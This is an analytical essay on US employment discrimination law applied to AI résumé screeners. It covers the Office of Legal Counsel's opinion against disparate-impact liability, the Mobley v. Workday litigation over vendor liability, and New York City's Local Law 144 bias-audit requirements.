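The claim about pressure rests on the fact that almost any job requirement excludes some group more than another. An employer that cannot easily defend its requirements is therefore always exposed to liability, and its simplest protection is to adjust its hiring until the groups' numbers match. The opinion adds that an employer often cannot know whether its hiring has an adverse impact until it studies the results by group. This gives employers a reason to test their software, but the Office of Legal Counsel considers it a defect in the law because it makes employers think about race whenever they evaluate a hiring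 practice.

The argument also depends on a broad definition of discrimination. Employers with a bad impact ratio are more likely to replace one neutral test with another, and few openly favour one race. Under the opinion, even replacing the test is intentional discrimination if the employer does it to change the racial balance, since members of the other group then lose places because of their race.

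### What the opinion takes from three Supreme Court cases

The opinion's main example of pressure on employers is *Ricci*, in which New Haven threw out a promotion exam after seeing the results by race. The city lost because it had no strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. The Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges this but also concludes from the case that even an unfounded fear of liability can lead an employer to discriminate.

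The majority in *Ricci* decided the case under Title VII and left the constitutional question open. On that question, the opinion relies mostly on a concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia, which no other justice joined. Scalia predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" and suggested that the doctrine might survive as "an evidentiary tool" for detecting intentional discrimination.

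In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court held that disparate-impact claims are available under the Fair Housing Act, but warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. Claimants therefore have to connect the disparity to a specific policy, and defendants must be allowed to explain the valid interest the policy serves. The OLC opinion applies these safeguards to employment. This is difficult to justify because the Fair Housing Act does not specify how a defendant must justify a disparity, while the 1991 amendments to Title VII do.

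The Office of Legal Counsel modeled its opinion on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). That case concerned section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which Congress had amended in 1982 to cover voting rules with discriminatory results. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that section 2 imposes liability only when the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, compared the new burden to requiring evidence of discriminatory intent. The office reasons that if the Court could read a statute about results that way, it can read Title VII the same way.

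### Three limits on a claim

The opinion would keep the familiar sequence of a disparate-impact case but make each step much harder for the person suing.

The opinion first lowers the employer's burden. A practice would satisfy business necessity if it is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements would be presumed job related, and an employer could be liable only for a practice with no plausible connection to the job. The Supreme Court struck down two of these kinds of practice in *Griggs*, where Duke Power used a diploma requirement and two aptitude tests. The company had judged that they would improve its workforce generally, which would probably be enough under the opinion's standard.

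A claimant would also need strict proof of cause, which means she would have to name the practice and allege facts showing that it produced the disparity before her case could proceed. For hiring software, this may be the most damaging of the three limits. An applicant usually cannot get an employer's logs until her suit has survived its early stages, and without them she has little way of showing that the ranker, rather than the chatbot or the recruiter, excluded people. The OLC opinion asserts that business necessity would be impossible to apply unless the claimant identified a specific practice, but it does not discuss the 1991 Act's exception for processes whose parts cannot be separated.

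Under the last limit, the less discriminatory alternative must serve the employer's goals just as well, with its cost and other burdens taken into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the claimant loses.

The reasoning behind this limit is that an employer who refuses an alternative with no disadvantages may well want the disparity, while one who refuses a costlier alternative has an innocent explanation. That is sensible if the aim is to detect intent. But employers also reject good alternatives out of habit, or because nobody wants to reopen a vendor contract, and the opinion's standard would rarely reach them.

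### The attack on validation

The Office of Legal Counsel objects to the validation rules partly because of their length. It counts 34 "essential" items in the Uniform Guidelines for documenting a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. The Office quotes the law professor Gail Heriot, who calls the requirements "incomprehensible" to the typical employer and notes that one popular manual on them is 192 pages long. The Office argues that the cost of complying deters employers from trying new hiring practices and tempts them to avoid lawsuits by balancing their hiring numbers across groups.

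The complaint about complexity is reasonable, because a personnel manager could not follow these rules without a psychologist or a lawyer. But the counts overstate the burden. Each list is for a different kind of study, and an employer normally needs only one. The lists cover documentation, and an employer can leave out an essential item if it justifies the omission. Some of the items the opinion singles out, such as the average scores, their spread and any correction for range restriction, belong in any competent study. Leaving them out would save an analyst very little work and make the result impossible to check.

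The opinion's argument is stronger when it compares the guidelines with the statute. Under the guidelines, the employer should identify which part of its hiring process caused an adverse impact, a task that Title VII assigns to the claimant. However, the guidelines describe the records that enforcement agencies want to see, and they do not change who must prove what in court.

Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* that the opinion would let businesses "hire based on performance". The Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group, said the opinion cleared the way for "a true meritocracy", according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). But employers would be freer to use useless tests as well as good ones,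 because a presumption that tests are job related removes the main legal reason to find out whether they predict performance.

### The replies

A group of former EEOC leaders published a rebuttal on 1 July 2026, which Husch Blackwell summarises. They rely first on the text of Title VII, which since 1964 has forbidden employers to classify people in ways that "deprive or tend to deprive" them of opportunities because of race and the other listed traits. The Office of Legal Counsel reads "because of" as referring to motive, so the wording alone does not settle the dispute.

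The 1991 amendments are harder to reconcile with the opinion, because Congress evidently thought disparate impact and intentional discrimination were different wrongs. Under the amendments, a claimant can win by showing that a practice causes a disparate impact and that the employer has failed to justify it, and neither step mentions intent. Congress also provided that business necessity is no defence to a claim of intentional discrimination, which would be odd if disparate impact were only a way of proving intent. And it allowed compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but expressly excluded practices that are unlawful because of their disparate impact.

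*Griggs* creates a similar problem. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that Duke Power's record of segregation and the timing of its tests showed at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That is persuasive as history, but Chief Justice Burger ruled against the company even though he left standing the finding that it had no discriminatory purpose.

The National Women's Law Center, in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion*, adds that Congress rejected part of *Wards Cove*, one of the cases the opinion draws its limits from. The point is weaker than it sounds, because the opinion acknowledges what Congress overrode and relies on *Wards Cove* mainly for the rule on causation, which survived. However, the opinion does lower the employer's burden of justification in practice, because an employer that starts with a presumption in its favour has much less to prove than the statute's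 word "demonstrate" implies.

Both groups also dismiss *Callais* as a voting case with different facts, and so does Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025 and joined the rebuttal. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) points out that the case concerned a state that had deliberately drawn a majority-minority district. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because Congress wrote both the voting statute and the employment statute to address results, and the Court narrowed the voting statute anyway. The better distinction is in what each law requires people to do. A state that wants to create a majority-minority district has to sort voters by race. An employer with a skewed test can comply with Title VII by proving that the test is job related or by no longer using it, and neither requires treating any applicant differently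 because of race.

The opinion doesn't bind the courts. It doesn't change the statute or the Supreme Court's precedents, and Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding only the EEOC, which asked for it. The National Women's Law Center cites a March 2026 case in which a federal judge in California rejected the same office's reading of a statute on funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Judges may still find parts of the opinion convincing, and employers' lawyers can now repeat its arguments in private suits.

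### An employer that drops a résumé ranker

Suppose an employer considering a résumé ranker tests it on last year's applications, which came from 1,000 white and 500 Black applicants. The ranker would have advanced 400 white and 120 Black applicants, which gives selection rates of 40% and 24% and an impact ratio of 0.60. The vendor has no evidence that the scores predict performance in the employer's jobs. The employer decides not to buy the ranker and gives every applicant a short work sample instead.

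In one sense the law pushed this employer to act on race, since the employer would have bought the ranker if it had not compared the groups. But Title VII did not require it to equalise the rates. When the employer saw the ratio of 0.60, it asked whether the ranker worked, and nobody could answer. If it had validated the scores, it could have used the ranker with the same ratio, unless someone identified a better alternative that it refused to adopt.

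Burrows's central defence of the doctrine is that the law forbids only unjustified impact, so an employer can always protect itself by choosing requirements that the job really calls for. She gives the example of a trucking company that rejected women for driving jobs because of a test. Many of the women had already done such work successfully, and the company had no evidence that the test was related to the job. The EEOC settled the case in 2021. The women complained that the test was a bad measure of driving ability, and the company could have answered with evidence that it was a good one.

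"Always" is too strong for a small employer, however. Suppose a validation study would cost $150,000 and the ranker would save $30,000 a year in recruiters' time. The employer would drop the ranker solely because of the figures on race, without learning whether it worked. Many small employers also hire too few people to run a useful study at any price. The Office of Legal Counsel has a point here, because these employers could justify the ranker through validation in theory but not in practice. For a company that would save $1 million a year, the same study is clearly worth the price, so the company is under pressure to find out whether the tool works.

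As the former EEOC leaders complain, the opinion offers no evidence on how many employers are in each position. Lucas was more specific when she told NPR that after 2020 some companies made hiring and promotion decisions based on race or sex and even paid managers for meeting diversity targets. If so, some of those decisions were probably illegal. But she attributed them to companies' voluntary public commitments to diversity, not to fear of disparate-impact suits.

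The next issue is whether dropping the ranker discriminates against white applicants. If the work sample also advances 520 people, but at equal rates for both groups, about 347 will be white and 173 Black, which is 53 fewer white applicants than the ranker advances. Nobody can identify those 53, because everyone takes the work sample under the same rules and no one has earned a place under the ranker. The firefighters in *Ricci*, by contrast, had studied for an exam, taken it and passed.

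The employer's purpose also matters. A practical test is whether the employer would also have dropped an unproven ranker that advanced 40% of Black applicants and 24% of white applicants. The Office of Legal Counsel itself insists that disparate impact protects white applicants equally. An employer that would reject the tool whichever group it disadvantaged is avoiding a screen it cannot justify. But if the employer would act only when Black applicants lose out, it is pursuing a particular racial balance, and its decision is much harder to defend.

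According to the opinion, applying the doctrine equally to every group does not cure the constitutional problem, because race still plays a role in the decision. To support treating a neutral change as discrimination, the opinion cites *Callais* and Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case. *Inclusive Communities* supports the opposite view. Justice Kennedy wrote there that "mere awareness of race" does not doom a race-neutral effort to solve a problem, and that courts in disparate-impact cases should concentrate on eliminating the offending practice. If a court could order this employer to abandon the ranker, it is difficult to see why the employer should be liable for discrimination for abandoning it earlier.

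That defence would not cover an employer that dropped the ranker to bring its ratio nearer to 1.0, despite having good evidence that the ranker identified the best workers and nothing equally good to replace it with. That decision would be about race. But Title VII would not have required it, since the employer could have won a lawsuit by presenting its evidence. At most, the government would have caused a mistaken fear of the law, which clearer rules on validation would reduce without changing the standard.

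Reading Title VII as a way to detect intent would have the largest effect on this employer. Nobody at the company or the vendor wanted to exclude Black applicants. The ranker learned its weights from old résumés, and comparing résumés with a job posting has at least a plausible connection to the job. A search for likely intent would therefore find nothing, whether the ratio was 0.60 or 0.20. Only a plainly arbitrary criterion, such as extra points for having played lacrosse, might fail the opinion's test, and an applicant would first have to discover it.

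The employer would also have less reason to run its own trial of hiring tools. Under the opinion's reading, about the surest way for an employer to lose is to refuse an equally good alternative, because the refusal suggests a discriminatory motive. An employer that compares several tools may therefore create evidence against itself.

Either reading can relieve the pressure on employers to balance their hiring numbers across groups. The courts' existing approach requires an employer to show that its tool is job related, while the OLC opinion requires it to show almost nothing. They treat a tool that predicts job performance in much the same way, and differ most over a tool that excludes one group and does not predict performance.

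### What employers still face

Private applicants can still sue under Title VII, and courts will apply the statute and *Griggs*. Bloomberg Government reports that labour economists and lawyers are telling employers to keep monitoring their hiring tests for this reason. But the economists said that fewer new clients had asked for broad audits in recent years. Companies may also feel freer to add tests and background checks.

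Private suits only partly replace EEOC enforcement. A worker who wins only on disparate impact can get a hiring order and lost pay, but not compensatory or punitive damages, so one rejected applicant's case is rarely worth a lawyer's time. Lawyers need a large group of applicants and a defendant with a lot of data. They must also pay for the statistical work that federal investigators used to do.

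Courts may weaken or end the doctrine itself. Lawyers and scholars told Bloomberg Government that the OLC opinion provides a basis for asking the Supreme Court to revisit *Griggs*. Overruling *Griggs* would not be enough, because the doctrine has been in Title VII since 1991. The Court would have to hold that part of the statute unconstitutional or reinterpret it, as it did the Voting Rights Act in *Callais*. Reinterpretation seems more likely, since the OLC opinion already contains the reasoning for it.

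If the EEOC finishes rescinding the Uniform Guidelines, employers will still need to prove business necessity in private cases, but they will have no official description of what proof is enough. According to the National Law Review, courts may continue to find the guidelines' principles persuasive, since they reflect decades of testing research and case law. An employer with a sound validation study therefore has good reason to keep it. An employer that has never done a study will find it harder to know when it has done enough, so withdrawing a supposedly burdensome rule may leave careful employers less certain.

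The same article advises employers to have their lawyers direct any analysis of hiring data, so that attorney-client privilege can keep it confidential. This makes it safer for a cautious employer to examine its own data, but it also means applicants and researchers will see fewer of the results. Privilege generally protects the analysis but not the underlying scores, so an applicant who obtains the scores can still have her own expert calculate the impact ratio. An employer that wants to use its study as a defence will normally have to disclose it.

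The federal position could also change again before courts resolve many of today's disputes. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, told Bloomberg Government that lawsuits over many current decisions were unlikely to come before President Trump's term ends. A later EEOC could resume investigations, and state regulators can already bring cases under the many state laws that still recognize disparate impact.

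The constitutional argument is also narrower than the government's policy. It depends on the strict scrutiny that courts apply to racial classifications. Courts are somewhat more tolerant of classifications by sex, but the opinion applies its limits to all of Title VII without separately justifying them for sex cases. A woman challenging a résumé ranker could argue that the constitutional problem, if there is one, does not require weakening her claim.

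Age is the clearest exception. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly leaves them aside because the Constitution does not treat age as a suspect classification. Age claims are easier to defend against, however, because an employer can show that its practice relied on a reasonable factor other than age instead of having to prove business necessity. Two federal appeals courts have also held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the Act. Other courts have allowed applicants' claims, and age is the basis of the collective action in *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known lawsuit over AI screening.

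## Who answers for a vendor's tool

An employer that screens people with a discriminatory résumé ranker can be liable under Title VII even if it bought the ranker from a vendor. But the employer usually cannot examine the model, and the vendor usually does not own the applicants' records. Title VII covers employers with at least 15 employees, employment agencies, labour unions and their agents. It does not mention software companies, so a vendor has its own legal reason to test only if a court places it in one of those categories. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in a San Francisco federal court in 2023 and has not reached trial.

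### Derek Mobley's hundred applications

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. Since 2017, he alleges, he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes some of these applications. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection at 1:50. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job that, he alleges, had the same requirements as the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

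Mobley filed a charge with the EEOC in June 2021. The agency dismissed it in November 2022, and he sued Workday on 21 February 2023, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). He did not sue the employers. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024, partly because it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" was discriminatory, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024).

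In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of his amended complaint proceed. She found it plausible that Workday's tools shared a discriminatory component, since employers in many industries had rejected him. She compared his rejections to a single employer rejecting all of more than 100 qualified applicants like him.

That comparison favors Mobley. In 2024, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday and made more than 27 million offers, according to testimony reported in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). About 7.6% of applications therefore led to an offer. If each application independently had that chance, a person who sent 100 would receive no offers about one time in 2,700. This is rare for one person, but it would probably happen to some of the many people who apply through Workday. One person's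 applications also aren't independent, because a gap in his work history or a badly written summary would count against him every time. Mobley's record was enough to start a lawsuit because Lin had to decide only whether the claim was plausible, but winning requires a comparison with other people's results.

### Agent, employment agency or neither

In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley. It argued that Workday could be liable as an employment agency, as an agent of employers or as an "indirect employer", according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024). Lin accepted the agent theory, rejected the employment agency theory and did not rule on the third.

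An employment agency is a business that regularly "procures" workers for employers, and Lin read "procures" as "finds". Mobley had found the jobs himself, and Workday's software was involved only once he applied. That reasoning may not apply to every hiring product. HiredScore, a vendor Workday bought in 2024, has a feature called Fetch that suggests people for open jobs. A company that mainly sold such a feature would look much more like an employment agency.

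The agent theory rests on Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination, which define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin concluded that a company is directly liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She relied on decisions by appeals courts in other regions. In one, *Spirt* (1982), the court held a company that ran retirement plans liable as an agent for using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. Lin reasoned that such a company shouldn't escape liability by selling employers software that does the same calculation.

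She also explained that not every software company is an agent. If an employer sorts workers by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing whom to hire. By contrast, Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, recommend some applicants and reject others.

Workday argued that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for what their agents do. In 1993 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had held that individual supervisors are not liable under Title VII. Lin replied that this decision protected people with limited resources whom employers already controlled, and that Workday did not fit that description. She asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that rejects graduates of historically Black colleges and doesn't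 tell its customers. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the filter to be liable for intentional discrimination. Without agent liability, apparently no one would be liable for intentional discrimination in that case.

The example is persuasive, but it concerns intentional discrimination, and Lin dismissed Mobley's intentional discrimination claims in the same order. In a disparate-impact case, the employer's ignorance is no defence, so an applicant can already sue the employer. The agent theory matters there in practice because Mobley would otherwise need more than 100 lawsuits, most of them over a single rejection, and none of the defendants could change the model for anyone else.

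Lin was ruling on allegations that Workday disputes. The company says its customers decide whom to reject. But Lin noted that Workday's website had advertised "automatically dispositioning" candidates, an industry term that includes rejecting them. If the evidence shows that the software only applies criteria each employer chose, Workday will be in the same position as the spreadsheet maker. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe their products as assistants, regardless of how recruiters use the scores.

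General-purpose language models are harder to classify. Unlike a spreadsheet, a chatbot that rates 50 résumés for a recruiter takes part in the decision. But the recruiter wrote the criteria, and the chatbot's maker never agreed to screen applicants for anyone. Employers that use a chatbot this way should assume that they alone are responsible for testing the results.

California law may hold vendors responsible even if a federal appeals court rejects Lin's reading. On 22 June 2026 she allowed claims under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Workday allegedly designs and operates its tools from its California headquarters, so the law can cover that conduct even when the applicant lives elsewhere. Workday argued that its liability should depend on its customers' liability.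 But the California Supreme Court had held in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023) that an employer's business agent can be directly liable for its own part in discrimination, so an applicant doesn't first have to prove a case against an employer.

### The "unified policy"

Mobley's age claim is proceeding as a collective action, which people must opt in to join, whereas a class action for damages normally includes everyone who fits the class definition unless they opt out. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed Mobley to notify people aged 40 or over who had applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations".

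Workday objected that employers choose whether to turn on its AI features and that any effect on older applicants could differ by employer. It also warned that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in that period, so hundreds of millions of people might be invited to sue. Lin answered that the size of the group was no reason to withhold notice.

On the main objection, she held that Workday's AI recommendation system was the "unified policy" that the applicants had in common. Whether the system disadvantages people over 40 is a question they all share, even if some employers rely on it more than others. She compared the case to one against Costco, whose promotion practices could be challenged nationwide although some regions showed no sign of discrimination. Workday can still present evidence that its system does not work uniformly. At this early stage, Mobley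 only had to make substantial allegations that the applicants were in a similar position.

Lin left one important definition to the parties. Candidate Skills Match, a Workday feature that compares an application with a job posting, reports results such as "strong", "good", "fair" and "low". She did not decide which of these count as a recommendation. Suppose applicants receive these scores:

| Score | Under 40 | 40 and over |
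|---|---|---|
| Strong | 25% | 15% |
| Good | 35% | 35% |
| Fair | 25% | 30% |
| Low | 15% | 20% |

The impact ratio for older applicants is 0.60 if only "strong" counts as a recommendation, 0.83 if "good" also counts, and 0.94 if every score except "low" counts. The best definition would match how recruiters use the scores. If they rarely open applications below "strong", a "good" score is in effect a rejection. But recruiters at different companies may behave differently, so a single definition for all of them is hard to defend.

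In July 2025 Lin also declined to remove from the case applicants who were screened only by technology Workday had newly acquired, according to Law360. The case therefore covers tools that Workday did not originally build.

### Why the age claim is both important and fragile

The age claim was the first to become a nationwide action because the Age Discrimination in Employment Act uses the procedure from wage law, which sets a low standard for notifying other workers. But the Act gives employers an easier defence than Title VII does, and it may not allow applicants to bring disparate-impact claims.

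An employer can defend against an age claim by arguing that it relied on a "reasonable factor other than age". In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), a city had given proportionately larger raises to junior police officers, who tended to be younger, to bring their pay closer to what nearby forces paid. The Supreme Court found this reasonable. It also said the city did not have to look for a less harmful way to achieve its goal, so age claims have no equivalent of the less discriminatory alternative. But in *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), the Court held that the employer must prove its factor was reasonable.

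An employer could therefore defend a preference for experience with recent software without a full validation study. A learned score is harder to defend this way, because the employer has to know what the factor is. A model might reward recent skills or penalise a graduation date of 1995, and the employer can't tell which from the score alone. Testing can also support the defence, because a 2012 EEOC regulation says that whether a factor is reasonable depends partly on whether the employer assessed its impact on older workers and tried to reduce the harm.

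The second difficulty is that the Act's disparate-impact provision covers practices that harm a person's "status as an employee". Congress added applicants to the matching provision of Title VII in 1972 but not to this one. In *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), a 58-year-old lawyer challenged a job advert that asked for no more than seven years' experience. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that he could not bring a disparate-impact claim because he was an applicant. The appeals court in Atlanta had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

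Lin disagreed with both courts on 6 March 2026. According to HR Dive (2026), Workday argued that Congress had tried and failed to extend the Act to applicants, and that courts no longer have to defer to the EEOC's view that the Act already covers them. Lin replied that an earlier ruling by her court had not depended on deference, and that she could still find the agency's longstanding view persuasive. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately.

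The Ninth Circuit could still reverse her, and the federal age claim would then fail for everyone in the collective, however strong the statistics. For now, a rejected applicant in Chicago may have a better chance joining the California case than suing at home. The California ruling gives a vendor with customers across the country a reason to test for age effects everywhere, since the same model scores applicants in every state.

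### Workday's case against a class

The plaintiffs' motion for class status on their other claims was due in January 2026. A week before the deadline, they asked for six more months, blaming late and incomplete documents from Workday, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026). Law360 reports that Lin thought the evidence suggested their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". The plaintiffs filed the motion on 14 September.

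On 10 November Workday opposed the motion for class certification and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. The proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability. Workday says they would include millions of applicants at hundreds of employers over six years. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

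Workday mainly argues that the plaintiffs have combined three different products. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. If so, evidence that Spotlight disadvantages women would be little evidence that Candidate Skills Match does. That is a good reason to certify a separate class for each feature, but a weaker reason to refuse a class for applicants who were all scored by the same feature.

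The plaintiffs' statistical evidence may be a bigger problem. Workday says their expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. It may be possible to fill the first gap with graduation years, which Lin suggested in 2025 as a stand-in for age, although older applicants often leave them out. The lack of an opinion on causation is more serious, because a low selection rate for Black applicants could come from the recruiter, the job requirements or who chose to apply, rather than the tool.

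Workday also points out that the plaintiffs described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This proves little because, with most applications ending that way anyway, a few people's accounts could not reveal a difference in rates between the two groups.

Comparing employers that have the feature on with those that have it off would still be useful. Suppose Black applicants advance at 85% of the white rate where the feature is off and at 65% where it is on. The feature would be a plausible cause of the difference, although employers that buy AI screening may also differ from the others in ways that affect these rates. Data from the same employers before and after they turned the feature on would be better evidence.

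### One practice or thousands

A Title VII claimant must identify the "particular employment practice" that caused the disparity. When thousands of employers use one model, the practice could be the model itself, each employer's use of it, or each employer's use of it for a particular job. Suppose a ranker advances 12% of men and 8% of women for every job, an impact ratio of 0.67. Whether anyone can prove that the gap is real depends on which of these counts as the practice.

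| What counts as the practice | Applicants | z | Who has most reason to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranker's use for one job | 100 men, 100 women | 0.9 | Almost nobody |
| Its use by one employer, for 20 such jobs | 2,000 men, 2,000 women | 4.2 | Larger employers |
| The model, at 1,000 such employers | 2 million men, 2 million women | 133 | The vendor |

If each job is a separate practice, most claims will fail for lack of data. Treating jobs separately fits the validation rules, which also apply job by job. But challenges to a model with the same flaw at 1,000 employers would rarely succeed.

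Treating each employer's use of the tool as a separate practice reflects the fact that employers write the posting, turn on the feature and decide how low a score they will consider. Large employers would have good reason to test, but small ones would learn little from their own data. Each employer might also have to discover the same defect separately.

If the model counts as the employment practice, the vendor has a strong reason to test it and can correct it for every customer. But the vendor could then be liable for a gap that comes from a few large customers' job requirements, and it would have to defend one score as job related for thousands of jobs. The pooled figures could also hide harm, for example if a ranker favours women for office jobs and disfavours them for warehouse jobs.

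A better approach is to divide the practice by who controls each part. The vendor controls the model, while the employer controls the posting, the cutoff and what its recruiters do with the scores. A vendor can often separate the effects of the two by comparing the groups' scores before any employer acts on them. For example, it could run the same 10,000 résumés against 200 job postings. If women score lower on nearly all of the postings for no reason related to the work, the model is the likely cause. If they score lower on only a few, those employers should examine their requirements. This division fits the statute's emphasis on cause, although Lin has not adopted it.

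The division is less clear when a model learns from each customer. Mobley alleges that one Workday feature can detect that an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. Workday said at a hearing that this feature only connects employers to other companies' AI tools. If a product worked as alleged, each customer would have a different model, but all the models would learn by the same method. A vendor could still test that method by training a model on the decisions of an invented employer that rejects older applicants, then checking whether the model copies the pattern.

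Separating the parts of a hiring process matters especially in age cases, because Congress did not extend Title VII's exception for inseparable processes to the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. An older applicant who cannot separate the score's effect from the recruiter's may have no claim based on either.

### Who can obtain the test data

Workday stores its customers' applicant data, but its standard contract provides that each customer owns its data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that on 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over that data. A party to a lawsuit has to produce only what it possesses or controls, and Beeler found that Workday had no right to obtain the records on demand. The contract allows Workday to disclose data under a court order, but she held that this did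 not give it control.

The plaintiffs can instead subpoena the employers, as Workday had suggested, according to Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025). But some employers responded to subpoenas by telling the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate. Without cooperation, applicants who want to test one shared model must collect its results from hundreds of companies they have not sued.

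Beeler also ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias testing. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed, because Workday had disclosed only that the tests existed.

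A vendor can therefore advertise that it tests for bias and keep the results secret, which does little for an employer that needs evidence about the tool it uses. If the vendor shares a privileged report with its customers, it risks losing the privilege. A vendor that wants both legal protection and informed customers probably needs two sets of tests, one for its lawyers and one it can share.

Beeler did order Workday to produce its federal workforce reports and contractor records, because Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff. These documents may show what Workday knew about disparities, but they cover only one company. In June, Lin also struck the plaintiffs' new theory that Workday was liable for how it screened its own applicants, because they had added it without permission.

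Employers can avoid some of these problems when they buy a tool. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises them to negotiate access to their own applicant and scoring data and to the results of any bias testing, and to agree on the vendor's duties if someone sues. An employer should also ask for a record of which model version produced each score. Otherwise, if the tool is updated midyear, one impact ratio could combine results from two versions.

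The vendor could do much of the work without taking ownership of its customers' data. With their permission, it could run the same calculation in each account and collect only the number of applicants in each group who received each score. Those counts would show whether a gap appears at one employer or at most of them. A vendor with more than 11,500 customers has little reason to rewrite its contract for a small customer, but it could add these terms to its standard contract.

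## New York City's compulsory bias audit

Workday could keep the results of its bias tests private because no federal law required it to publish them. New York City's Local Law 144 requires publication, but only by employers and only for some tools. An employer may use a covered tool to screen people for jobs in the city only if an independent auditor has calculated the tool's impact ratios within the past year and the employer has posted a summary online. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), no other jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

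### Which tools the law covers

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation. The software must also "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", a phrase the law leaves undefined. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines it narrowly. The law applies only if the employer:

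- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion; or
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion that a person or another method had reached.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their tools exempt. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which represents employers, writes that the law doesn't apply to an employer whose human managers play the predominant role in its decisions.

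Under that test, an employer may avoid an audit even when the software's score largely determines who advances. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a software score worth 30%, a recruiter's rating worth 35% and a writing sample worth 35%. The score is not the heaviest criterion, so the employer probably needs no audit. But if nearly everyone gets 7 out of 10 from the recruiter and on the writing sample, the score will determine most of the ranking. Another employer that used the same model but weighted its score at 40%, more than any other criterion, would need an audit every year.

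The rules also exclude software whose inputs and weights a person has set by hand. As Groves and colleagues point out, this exempts the software even if someone chose the weights in order to discriminate. Searching old résumés for people to invite to apply is also exempt, according to the department's list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), so a feature like Workday's Fetch would usually need no audit. These exemptions do not affect Title VII.

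### What a covered employer must do

The employer has to post the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection or scoring rates and their impact ratios. It must also post the number of applicants whose race or sex was unknown and the date it began using the tool. This information has to stay online for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

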